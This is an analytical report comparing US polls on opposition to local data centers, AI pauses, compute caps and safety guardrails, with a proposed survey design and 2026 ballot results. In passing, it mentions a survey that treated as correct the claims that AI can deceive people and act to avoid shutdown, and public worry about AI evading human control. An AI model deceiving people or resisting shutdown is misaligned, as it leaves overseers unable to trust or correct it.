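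The table covers polls about data centers near respondents' homes and counts only the people who took a side, which makes the polls easier to compare. It includes a June survey of 3,200 adults from the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute.

| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Oppose | Support | Opposed among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
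| Gallup, March | Adults | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Change Research, April | Registered voters | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
| Milltown, in Axios, May | Registered voters | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| UVA National Security Institute, June | Adults | 65% | Under 20% | Over 76% |
| Emerson College Polling, July | Likely voters | 63% | 27% | 70% |
| Public First, in Route Fifty, August | Americans | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| Rutgers-Eagleton Poll, October | New Jersey residents | 72% | 21% | 77% |

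Six of the seven polls now fall between 64% and about 80%. Milltown's figure is far below the rest, so neutral answers can't fully explain it. Milltown's clients would presumably welcome a low number, but they would not welcome the three-to-one support for a freeze that the same survey found. The wording of the local question, or what respondents read just before it, may explain the low figure.

The freeze polls are also closer to each other when only people who took a side are counted. Among them, 75% supported a moratorium in Milltown's survey, as did 67% in both Wisconsin and the union's New Jersey poll. But neutral people might not split the same way if pressed, and they may be the easiest to persuade once a campaign against a freeze begins.

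The word "temporary" probably adds support, though none of these pollsters tested it by changing that word alone. The best indirect evidence comes from Milltown's survey, where support for a moratorium was 15 points higher than opposition to a site near home. That means at least 15% of voters would halt construction even though they don't object to a data center nearby. Axios suggests that such people are wary of the pace and terms of the buildout and see a pause as a way to get questions answered.

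A permanent ban can be popular too. Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers* reports that in April, 56% of New Jersey voters said they would support a law banning data centers in their own town and 22% would oppose it. Asking about the respondent's own town, though, raises support for any restriction. Support for a moratorium drops sharply when a question offers regulation as an alternative, to 23% in a July poll published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

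The answer options in a poll seem to matter more than whether it covers adults, registered voters or likely voters. Adults in Gallup's survey were more opposed than likely voters in Emerson's, while opposition among registered voters ranges from 34% in Milltown's poll to 75% in Heatmap's. The group polled could still make some difference, because educated people vote more. In Emerson's July survey, 79% of people with postgraduate degrees opposed a local data center, compared with 37% of those with a high school degree. Gallup found no meaningful difference by education in March, when respondents had no neutral option. Perhaps people with less schooling are more often undecided, not more often in favor.

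### The reasons people give

People stress different reasons when they use their own words than when they choose from a list. In an April web survey, half of the opponents told Gallup that data centers use too many resources, with 18% mentioning water and 18% energy. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports that 22% mentioned quality of life, including traffic and property values, about 20% higher bills and living costs, and 16% pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself.

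Higher electricity bills were the most common objection in two surveys that gave respondents a list of reasons. Bove (2026) reports in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* that 67% of voters in Milltown's survey cited rising energy bills and 59% cited the prospect that companies would keep the gains from AI. About half were concerned about the local environment. Lundry reports that in an October survey that OpenAI paid for, 23% cited higher bills, 15% cited harms from AI, 15% cited strain on the grid, and 13% cited water use.

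The two kinds of result may not differ much, since a person who tells an interviewer that data centers use too much electricity may well be thinking of their own bill. But another Gallup comparison suggests that environmental worry matters more than the lists imply. People who worry about the environment were 26 points more likely to oppose a local data center than people who don't. For worry about the supply and cost of energy, the gap was only eight points.

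People cite jobs mainly as a reason to support data centers. Fifty-five percent of supporters mentioned job opportunities to Gallup. Opponents seem unconvinced that the community gains much. Only 8% of New Jersey voters in Stockton University's April poll thought data centers generally benefit the places where they are built.

AI is a common complaint but rarely the first one people give. Mentioning it in a question also has little effect. Change Research described data centers to some voters as powering technologies such as AI, and to others as facilities that store information and process data. Opposition to building them nationally was 55% in the first group and 51% in the second, and the answers about local sites hardly differed. This seems to be only weak evidence that people aren't objecting to AI, because by April 2026 many probably knew what the new data centers were for, even if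 the question didn't mention it.

### Opponents who don't live near one

Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's survey said they knew of a data center near their home, according to Axios, so seeing or hearing one probably doesn't explain most of the opposition. Most opponents know about data centers from the news, social media, or other people.

For comparison, Bove, writing about the same survey, reports that 8% of all Americans are sure they live near a data center and another 15% think they might. If both reports are right, opponents are no more likely than other people to know of one nearby. Bove also cites an April study by the Pew Research Center, which similarly found that living close to a data center has little effect on people's opinions. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of one, according to the study. Many of them must either not know it is there or not think of five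 miles as near.

These findings concern existing data centers, but much of the conflict is about proposed ones. According to Pew figures reported by Axios, 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, while two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. People fighting a proposed data center nearby could truthfully tell a pollster that there is none near their home. Heatmap found rural voters almost ten points more likely than others to support a moratorium, which fits this explanation, but Gallup found no meaningful difference between urban and rural residents in March.

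Data centers can also raise bills for people who live far from any site. More than half of Heatmap's respondents hold data centers largely responsible for rising electricity prices. But Bove notes that in most of the country, data centers have probably added less to prices than storm damage and the utilities' own spending have.

So noise, traffic and spoiled views can't be the main source of opposition nationally, even if they dominate particular zoning fights. The New Jersey results are compatible with this. Voters there object more when they imagine a data center in their own town, whereas Pew compared people who already live near one with people who don't, and a proposed data center can worry people more than one they have stopped noticing.

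Miquel Vila, lead analyst at the monitoring project Data Center Watch, told Bove that many opponents with no data center site near them see data centers as "the embodiment of AI" and want to stop them to stop AI. Surveys by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute lend this some support. The institute has collected more than 7,300 responses since June 2026, including those from an experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) attributes the opposition to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government, not to proximity. People also expected fewer local jobs and other benefits from a data center than from a warehouse.

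The researchers randomly assigned the facility each person read about, but not how much that person trusted technology companies. The link between distrust and opposition is therefore probably a correlation, and either could cause the other, since a fight over a data center may make people distrust the company behind it. Opponents in the June survey also said little about AI in their explanations. Their most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment", according to the UVA National Security Institute, and "water" and "power" were the most common in both parties. Distrust could still contribute to these answers if it makes people doubt a company's promises about water use.

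To test how firm the opposition is, respondents to the same survey were asked what one-time tax rebate would win their support. Among the 2,642 who did not already support a local data center, the median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million. Twenty-two percent of these respondents would accept only a rebate above $1 million. Some of them may oppose a data center whatever the payment, and others may have disliked the question. People often name a high price when nobody is offering them money, so the median is at best a rough guide to what a developer would have to pay.

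## How many people want AI development paused or capped?

About two-thirds of Americans say AI is developing too fast, and a similar share supports a pause when a pollster describes one and asks for a yes or no. Only three in ten choose a halt when slowing down is another option. No recent poll seems to have asked about a compute cap, so these results are only indirect evidence of how people would view one.

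### The pace of AI

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February 2026, and YouGov found the same share in July. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in a late September poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling and had a margin of error of 2.9 points.

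| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS survey, in *AI policy insights*, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, July 2026 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Sixteen percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose "too fast", "about right" or "too slow". The share saying "too fast" was nearly the same in both polls. Undecided people who have to answer apparently choose one of the other two options, so the two-thirds who say "too fast" probably believe it.

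That share hardly moved between February and September 2026, even though September brought public warnings from AI researchers about losing control of their systems. Opposition to nearby data centers, by contrast, rose by about 20 points within the year in both POLITICO's and Emerson's polls. If people opposed data centers mainly because AI was moving too fast for them, the two numbers should have risen together. (Unease about AI could have deepened, though, without changing how many people feel it.)

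Wording somewhat affects the answers even to a question as simple as whether AI is moving too fast. In a YouGov poll of May 9 to 11, 71% said it was. When a similar question was asked about three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said so, according to YouGov (2026), so the overall figure must have been below 71%.

Which age group is more cautious about AI depends on the question. In early 2026, voters over 65 were more likely than voters under 30 to tell Fox News that the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. But in December 2025, when Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China", the younger group was more likely to choose careful development. Perhaps older voters dislike having AI in daily life but worry more about China.

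Most people want the government involved in AI, though those who say AI is moving too fast don't necessarily support a law. About eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

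### Stopping, slowing down or banning

The poll most favorable to an AI pause comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. In early September 2026, it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal; 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, Common Dreams reported. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. The nine-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is small compared with the 30-point gap on Wisconsin's data center question.

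Voters had to accept or reject a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence together, so the result doesn't show how popular either would be alone. They also rated a short description rather than the bill itself, which Sanders and Casar unveiled two weeks after the poll came out. The bill's ban on systems with even one "precursor" trait might have reduced support if voters had known about it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes the question without quoting it, so it is unclear whether voters read any argument against the proposal.

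Later in September, Quinnipiac University gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had also reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

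These results are compatible with the 68% from Data for Progress, because people who would accept a pause can say yes to one even if they would pick an option they like better from a list. If the two samples were alike, at least 38 of every 68 supporters of the Sanders-Casar proposal would not have picked a stop from Quinnipiac's list. A member of Congress can use a yes-or-no poll to estimate how many voters might object to a pause, and a poll with a list of options to estimate how many would be dissatisfied with anything less.

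Quinnipiac's respondents agreed more on safety standards. Eighty-six percent would require AI companies to meet independent standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not. Third Way found nearly the same level of support for standards in July. Both polls contradict the theories that predict weak support for technical procedures, at least when the procedures have appealing names.

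### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, commissioned a longer survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the research firm Bryson Gillette. The firm questioned 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Before asking for opinions, it defined "superhuman AI" as systems that greatly outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and "expert-level AI" as systems that work independently and match skilled professionals across many fields.

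Sixty-four percent of U.S. respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). On a separate question, 64% said that developers should wait for such proof before building superhuman AI or should never build it. Only 30% chose "never", which suggests that the permanent ban may have been the less popular part of the Sanders-Casar proposal. For expert-level AI, 17% chose "never" and another 40% wanted developers to wait. Five percent wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible.

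The pause in this survey closely resembles the "stop" option in Quinnipiac's, yet it got more than twice as much support. Concern about AI did not fall in the year between the polls, so the question format probably explains most of the difference. Bryson Gillette's respondents rated each approach separately and could support as many as they liked. Seventy-three percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% supported both that and an immediate pause. A person can consistently want a pause followed by slow development, but the ratings don't show which they would choose if they could have only one.

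### Polls about computing power

No recent poll appears to have asked the public about a limit on computing power. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors slower AI development, has polled on AI since 2023, but its best-known early question was about the pace of development. In August 2023, 72% of respondents preferred slowing it down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The advocacy group Public Citizen still cites the 72% figure in its list of polls, *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

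One of the institute's questions from June 2024 came a little closer. Fifty percent of voters wanted the US to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements". Twenty-three percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China, TIME reported. MIRI's draft agreement is also meant to prevent every country from building such a system, but the question didn't mention chips, training or computing power.

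A University of Maryland survey, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that registered voters want the US to help create an international agency to regulate "large-scale AI projects". These would include a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but an agency can regulate projects without limiting their size, so the finding is closer to support for a compute threshold than for a cap.

Support for a pause is a poorer guide to support for compute caps than a direct question would be, partly because caps vary so much. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would forbid new training runs far smaller than those of 2023, and most people would call that stopping. A high cap that officials adjust every year might seem more like slowing down. Judging by Quinnipiac's results, support for a cap might therefore range from 30%, the share who want to stop, to 77%, the share who want to stop or slow down. Some of those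 people might still reject the means of enforcement, such as a worldwide registry of chips.

A pollster could avoid stating the limit as an exponent by asking whether the government should ban companies from training AI with more computing power than today's largest models used. For the answers to be informative, the pollster would also have to mention a downside, such as slower medical research.

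### What an answer means when the policy is new

Few respondents have a settled opinion on an AI pause before a pollster asks. Many form one on the spot, based on the wording of the question and their general feelings about AI, technology companies and government. Their answers help predict how people would first react to a proposal, but are less useful for predicting opinion after a year of advertising from both sides.

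**Wording.** The AI Policy Institute asked its 2023 question in two versions. The share who wanted to slow AI down was 72% in both, but the share who wanted to speed it up was 8% in the less detailed version and 15% in the more detailed one. Mentioning a rival country can have a larger effect. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66% of Americans prefer policies that limit rapid AI development, but that support weakens when people hear that China could take the lead.

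Some poll questions combine a policy with a reason for supporting it. In a January 2024 poll listed by Public Citizen, 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". Respondents who wanted regulation for another reason, or who doubted that the risks were large, had no accurate way to answer.

**Acquiescence** is the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes. Bryson Gillette's results may show it. Regulation "like pharmaceuticals" and regulation "like software" both ranked among the three most popular approaches, although drug companies must run years of trials before they can sell a drug, while most software goes straight to customers. Majorities also accepted nearly every argument on both sides. Sixty-seven percent called solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop superhuman AI,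 and 66% called the danger of losing control a good reason not to. These answers could equally reflect honest ambivalence, since both arguments are reasonable.

Among respondents who scored high on Bryson Gillette's test of what AI can already do, 72% thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never exist, compared with 49% of low scorers. This suggests that acquiescence doesn't explain most of the support for a pause, because if it did, the people who knew least should have agreed most readily. But the test probably exaggerates the difference, since it counted as correct the answers that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which worried people were more likely to give. However, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development.

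A poll's sponsor rarely needs to falsify anything to get favorable results, because it can choose the questions, their order and the results it publicizes. Bryson Gillette told respondents that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. Some researchers believe this, but it also makes a pause sound urgent. The same introduction mentioned both benefits and risks, so the survey wasn't crudely one-sided.

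Comparing polls from sponsors with different aims is a better check. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with keeping the US ahead of China in technology. In their 2025 survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible, a split about as lopsided as Quinnipiac's. So general support for safety rules doesn't depend on who pays for the poll, but the evidence for an outright pause comes more from groups that want one.

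Another remedy is to inform people before asking them. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, briefs respondents on AI and then has them judge arguments for and against each proposal. It reports that 74% favored making companies disclose, on request, how they trained AI that makes decisions about people, up from 72% in 2024. A majority also found the argument about government overreach convincing, so about a quarter or more of respondents must have accepted the main objection and supported the rule anyway. Support from people who have considered an objection is more informative than a quick yes. The rule was also fairly technical and concerned training, though it required disclosure and did not limit training.

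Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) gave respondents no answer options. The firm recorded 1,087 adults speaking freely about AI, reasoning that multiple-choice questions hide mixed feelings. Such recordings could show whether people bring up a pause unprompted. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) instead made voters choose between policies.

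### An experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features instead of rating each feature. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Quotas for age, gender and education made each national sample resemble its country's population.

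Respondents saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI side by side. Each proposal combined three features, which the software varied at random:

- Its purpose was either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation.
- Its authors were either government authorities or technology firms.
- It applied either nationally or internationally.

People compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both on a seven-point scale. Since the proposals' features varied at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could calculate how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a proposal. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, can't affect the choices because picking one proposal means rejecting the other.

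Safety had by far the largest effect. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation (about 56% against 44%). The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap somewhat understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, which moves the two averages toward 50%. Where the purposes differed, the safety proposal must have won about 61% of the time. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the 80% or 86% in polls that ask about safety rules directly. Part of the difference comes from averaging seven countries. Americans, Britons and Germans preferred safety more strongly than the rest, and the result in China was not statistically significant.

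Americans also preferred rules written by government to rules written by technology firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while people in the other five countries preferred international ones. This matters for compute caps because MIRI's agreement would need both the US and China. The Sanders-Casar bill would also direct the US to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Americans' lack of a preference isn't much of an obstacle, however, because even the less popular features got favorable average ratings across the whole sample.

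None of the proposals included a pause or a cap, and none concerned the training of large models. Both options in each pair were regulations, so respondents could not choose to leave AI alone. The experiment suggests that people tend to choose safety when they have to weigh it against innovation. This is a narrower conclusion than the pause polls seem to support, but the evidence for it is stronger. Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices, but respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favored safety less strongly than everyone else. Most members of Congress come from that group.

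## Which support holds when people must choose?

Most people who would halt data center construction or AI development seem to prefer safety rules when pollsters offer that option. The best evidence comes from forced-choice questions, in which people pick between two policies instead of rating one alone. Respondents prefer both kinds of halt to having no rules, but they prefer regulation to either halt. No published survey seems to include a choice between a construction freeze and a compute cap.

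### Bans against guardrails

The AI Policy Institute asked the same 1,007 likely voters to make matching choices about AI models and data centers on June 10 and 11, 2026. It recruited them from opt-in online panels, and the margin of error was 4.2 points.

Voters compared three approaches to AI models, two at a time (full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines*, 2026). Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", developers would have to take safety and security measures, including ones to prevent AI from being used to create bioweapons or from evading human control. The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved them safe. This is an AI pause but not necessarily a compute cap, since the question includes no measure of a system's power.

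The data center questions had the same structure. Voters could choose to keep new data centers out of their community, allow them with no AI-specific rules, or allow them with guardrails on the AI systems inside. These guardrails could include safety requirements, transparency rules and help for displaced workers.

A month later, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,202 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which covered different safeguards. In one question, voters chose between a moratorium and a set of rules on transparency, community input, public benefit funding and electric bills. In another, they were asked whether to let a data center proceed if it disclosed its electricity use, paid for its own grid infrastructure and went through a public review.

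| Halt | Alternative | Chose the halt | Chose the alternative | Chose neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new data centers in the community (AI Policy Institute) | Data centers with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No new data centers in the community (AI Policy Institute) | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Moratorium on all new data centers (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Rules on bills, transparency and community input | 23% | 57% | 21% |
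| Stop a proposed data center (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Let it proceed if it meets the conditions | 24% | 58% | 18% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) | Guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the local data center ban kept two-thirds of its support when respondents could also choose guardrails, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only one-third. At first sight, opposition to data centers looks much firmer than opposition to more powerful AI.

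However, the difference may come from the guardrails. Rules for AI systems don't address a voter's worries about water or electric bills, but a voter who wanted to ban more powerful AI for fear of losing control of it could choose guardrails described in the question as preventing that. When Morning Consult offered safeguards that addressed local complaints, 23% or 24% supported stopping data centers, close to the 21% who supported the AI ban.

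The two pollsters asked different questions, so the match between their numbers could be partly coincidence. Morning Consult's wording also favored the rules. That option listed four protections and offered "responsible" data centers, while the moratorium would halt "all" construction and had no end date.

As with the pause polls, support is much higher when people are asked only whether they agree with a single statement. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, compared with the 21% who chose the ban. Since 66% preferred guardrails to a ban, at least 48% of voters must have both agreed with the statement and preferred guardrails. These views are compatible because guardrails could include such a condition.

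### What the sponsors wanted to know

The AI Policy Institute favors slower AI development and wrote its own survey questions. Its *New Polling* (2026), on a survey of competitive House districts, argued that voters "want lawmakers to act". The data center results suit the institute's campaign because they suggest that the industry could reduce local opposition by accepting AI regulation.

The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), overstated the poll results. According to the release, a majority supports a local data center with guardrails, and 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept one. Those party figures come from a question whose only other option was a data center without AI rules. When voters could also choose a ban on both, 47% accepted the data center with guardrails, including 54%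 of Republicans and 44% of Democrats. An equal share of Democrats chose the ban.

The institute also says its forced choices pair each option with its strongest objection, but the questions about bans don't. They include no drawbacks of a ban, such as lost construction jobs or slower medical research, and no doubts about whether guardrails would work. In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat some of its earlier questions and got similar results, which suggests its panels are reliable but doesn't address the wording of these questions.

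Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI regulation, so it too has reason to welcome a result that favors rules. The headline of its *New Poll* (2026), that voters "prefer guardrails and transparency over moratoriums", fairly describes the result of its forced-choice question. Its slides, *Data Center National Polling* (2026), present another question less carefully. On that question, 42% wanted data centers under stronger rules and 29% wanted communities to limit construction. The slides combine these into a 71% majority for "stronger rules or limits", although the two groups disagree about whether to keep building.

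### When the alternative is more construction

A freeze fares better when the alternative is building more power plants than when it is consumer protections. According to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026), 45% of respondents told Morning Consult that the country should reduce electricity demand by halting data center construction, while 38% said it should keep building data centers and increase the electricity supply.

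An older experiment found a similar pattern. *Views of AI and data centers* (Cousens, Smith and Russell, 2025) reports a December 2025 survey in which 1,000 registered voters compared an argument for building data centers with two replies. The reply that the country should build while protecting consumers and the environment beat the argument by 44 points. The reply that the country should slow or stop construction won by only four. Voters were almost evenly divided on a local data center at the time, with about a third unsure, so the call to stop would probably do better now.

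### Policies rated one at a time

In Third Way's July survey and DHM Research's Oregon poll, voters rated policies separately, so they could support all of them. Safety standards had more support than a freeze in both, but that doesn't show that voters would pick the standards if they had to choose between the two.

In Third Way's survey, 65% supported the construction pause and 84% supported safety standards, so at least 49% must have supported both. The pause ranked in the bottom three mainly because voters liked most of the other proposals even more. In another Third Way survey, *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices* (2026), a ban on new data centers ranked 15th, and the think tank concluded that voters don't expect "the progressives' proposal" to cut energy costs much. Third Way clearly prefers regulation to a ban. Whittaker reads the July results as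 a wish to "manage AI, not stop it", but 62% of the same voters would make data centers harder to build.

The wording of the pause matters because a halt "until AI regulations are developed" is a way of getting rules, as in the Moratorium Act. Someone who chooses rules over a moratorium when forced to pick one might still support a moratorium that ends when Congress passes the rules.

DHM Research, an Oregon polling firm, asked 600 of the state's registered voters between July 23 and 28 to rate ten policies, five that would help the AI industry and five that would restrict it. The firm paid for the survey itself. In its *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026), 66% of voters supported a temporary halt on new AI data centers and 25% opposed it. Eighty-nine percent would require the companies behind the most powerful models to run safety tests and report risks to the state, and 5% would not. Seventy-three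 percent strongly supported this requirement, compared with 49% for the halt.

Support for a halt depended heavily on what people thought of AI. According to DHM Research's *Oregonians Want Limits on Data Centers and AI*, 81% of voters with a negative impression of AI favored the halt, compared with 40% of those with a positive one. Safety tests had the support of 92% and 88% of these groups, respectively. A halt would therefore lose much of its support if people came to like AI, while a testing rule would lose very little.

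Oregon's politicians now face a similar choice. In August, four progressive state lawmakers called for a three-year moratorium on large data centers. But the governor's advisory committee did not appear to be considering a ban and was instead looking at how to manage further development (VanderHart, 2026, *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests*).

### Does a freeze divide the parties more?

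In the best-known results, the parties were much further apart on a data center freeze in Wisconsin and Oregon than on the Data for Progress question about an AI pause. The contrast is weaker when other polls are included.

| Poll (2026) | Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marquette Law School Poll, Wisconsin, August | Ban construction for at least a year | 83% | 53% | 30 |
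| DHM Research, Oregon, July | Temporarily halt new AI data centers | 77% | 51% | 26 |
| Heatmap, national, May | Halt new data centers nationally | 66% | 55% | 11 |
| AI Policy Institute, national, June | Allow no local data centers, rather than ones without AI rules | 63% | 49% | 14 |
| AI Policy Institute, national, June | Ban more powerful AI for now, rather than have no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 |
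| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, national, September | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 72% | 63% | 9 |

Chance alone probably can't explain why the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 26 points in Oregon but nine points in the Data for Progress poll. The detailed tables in DHM Research's *DHM Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026) cover 192 Democrats and 144 Republicans, so the margin of error on the Oregon gap is about ten points. The margin on the Data for Progress gap is probably around six points, if roughly a third of that sample belonged to each party.

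But DHM's method may have widened the partisan gap it found. Before asking voters for their own views, DHM asked which party was more likely to take each position. Fifty-eight percent linked a data center halt to Democrats and only 17% to Republicans, so some Republicans may have rejected it because they saw it as a Democratic idea. This can't be the whole explanation, because 51% also linked safety tests to Democrats, yet the parties differed by just five points on those.

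The gap between the parties in a single state poll can also change within months. On the Marquette Law School Poll's question about costs and benefits, the parties were 30 points apart in February 2026, 15 in March, 21 in July and 30 again in August. Wisconsin had a governor's race under way in August, which may have made voters think more about party.

The AI Policy Institute's survey allows the fairest comparison because it used the same country, dates, sample and question format for both policies. The partisan gap was 14 points for data centers and 17 for AI, each with a margin of error of about seven points, so the survey gives no sign that a freeze is the more partisan idea. When guardrails were the alternative, the gap was 15 points for data centers and eight for AI. An AI ban might have fewer partisan supporters once people can choose a milder policy, but the difference could easily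 be chance. Heatmap's gap on a national freeze was also close to the Data for Progress gap. State freezes in Wisconsin and Oregon seem to divide the parties, but the evidence doesn't show that freezes in general divide them more than an AI pause would.

### How firm is the support?

Roughly a fifth to a quarter of voters would choose each halt even if they could instead have safeguards that addressed their complaint. This estimate rests on only a few questions and could be somewhat low, since 30% chose the "stop" option in Quinnipiac's poll. Still, there is no sign here that either halt has a much larger core of support.

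The rest of the support is conditional, but not necessarily weak. These pollsters described guardrails as if officials would adopt them and companies would obey, which many voters may doubt. In Third Way's survey, only 30% thought the federal government was best suited to regulate AI and other technology, and 21% chose state or local government. In Morning Consult's July poll, 80% of voters agreed that large technology companies have too much power over communities in data center negotiations. If a county board must decide on a building application and has no rules to offer, the 57% who would refuse an unregulated data center are a better guide than the 38%.

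The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) confirms that opinion on local data centers has moved faster than opinion on AI. Local opposition rose 12 points in four months, to 61% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in June and July, while the share expecting AI to affect the country negatively stayed at about 39%. Views that formed this quickly might also change quickly, but none of these surveys tracked the same people over time.

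### A direct test

A survey that compared the two instruments would need descriptions that differ only in what they stop. Both could be national, last two years and begin on the same date:

- **Freeze:** No company may build or expand a large AI data center. Companies may use existing data centers to train models of any size.
- **Cap:** No company may train an AI model with more computing power than the largest model so far. Companies may keep building data centers.

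The pollster would randomly divide respondents into three groups. One would choose between the freeze and the cap, another between the freeze and safety standards, and the last between the cap and safety standards. Every group should also be able to answer "neither" or "not sure", and the pollster should then ask whether respondents would accept both policies. Otherwise, someone who wants both but picks the freeze would look the same as someone who wants only the freeze.

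Researchers should also randomly assign some respondents to read about standards for AI safety and others to read about standards for electric bills and water. This would show whether the data center ban held up better in the AI Policy Institute's survey because people supported it more firmly or because the guardrails didn't address respondents' complaints about data centers.

Respondents should then read arguments on both sides and choose again. Opponents could argue that the freeze could reduce construction jobs and local tax revenue, that the cap could delay medical discoveries, and that other countries might ignore either. The National Security Institute has already used a before-and-after design to test which investments would win support for data centers. The University of Maryland survey, which also presents arguments before asking people to choose, suggests that support for a ban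 can persist after people read the case against it. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons convincing, but 74% still wanted the treaty.

Some respondents, chosen at random, should see the cap stated in FLOP rather than as a comparison with today's largest model. If many more of them answered "not sure", the technical wording would be the problem rather than the policy. Randomly naming a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor or no sponsor would test how easily each policy becomes partisan.

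About 1,000 people in each of the three groups would give a margin of error of roughly three points on the main choices. Comparing gaps between the parties requires a larger sample. Even with 2,000 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two gaps would be about seven points.

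## What did voters do when data centers were on the ballot?

On November 3, 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers. The side favoring restrictions won 46 of them, according to Alex Lundry, who built a website to track the results. That side took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, and about 77% in the median measure. Most of the places were small, but in Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 ballots favored restrictions. In Alhambra, a California city of 80,000, 83% voted to lock in an existing ban.

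The 73% is close to the 71% of Gallup's respondents who opposed a data center in their area in March, so opposition didn't shrink when people cast real votes. But these places weren't typical, because someone had to collect signatures or persuade a council to hold each vote, and that is most likely to happen where a developer has already proposed a site. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped local leaders draft ballot language in many communities. Towns without an organized opposition might have voted differently.

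The side seeking to restrict data centers won 46 of the 47 measures. It won 33 of the 34 in which it needed a "yes" vote, and all 13 in which a "yes" meant allowing a data center. Unsure voters often vote "no", but that can't explain these results, since most of the wins required a "yes".

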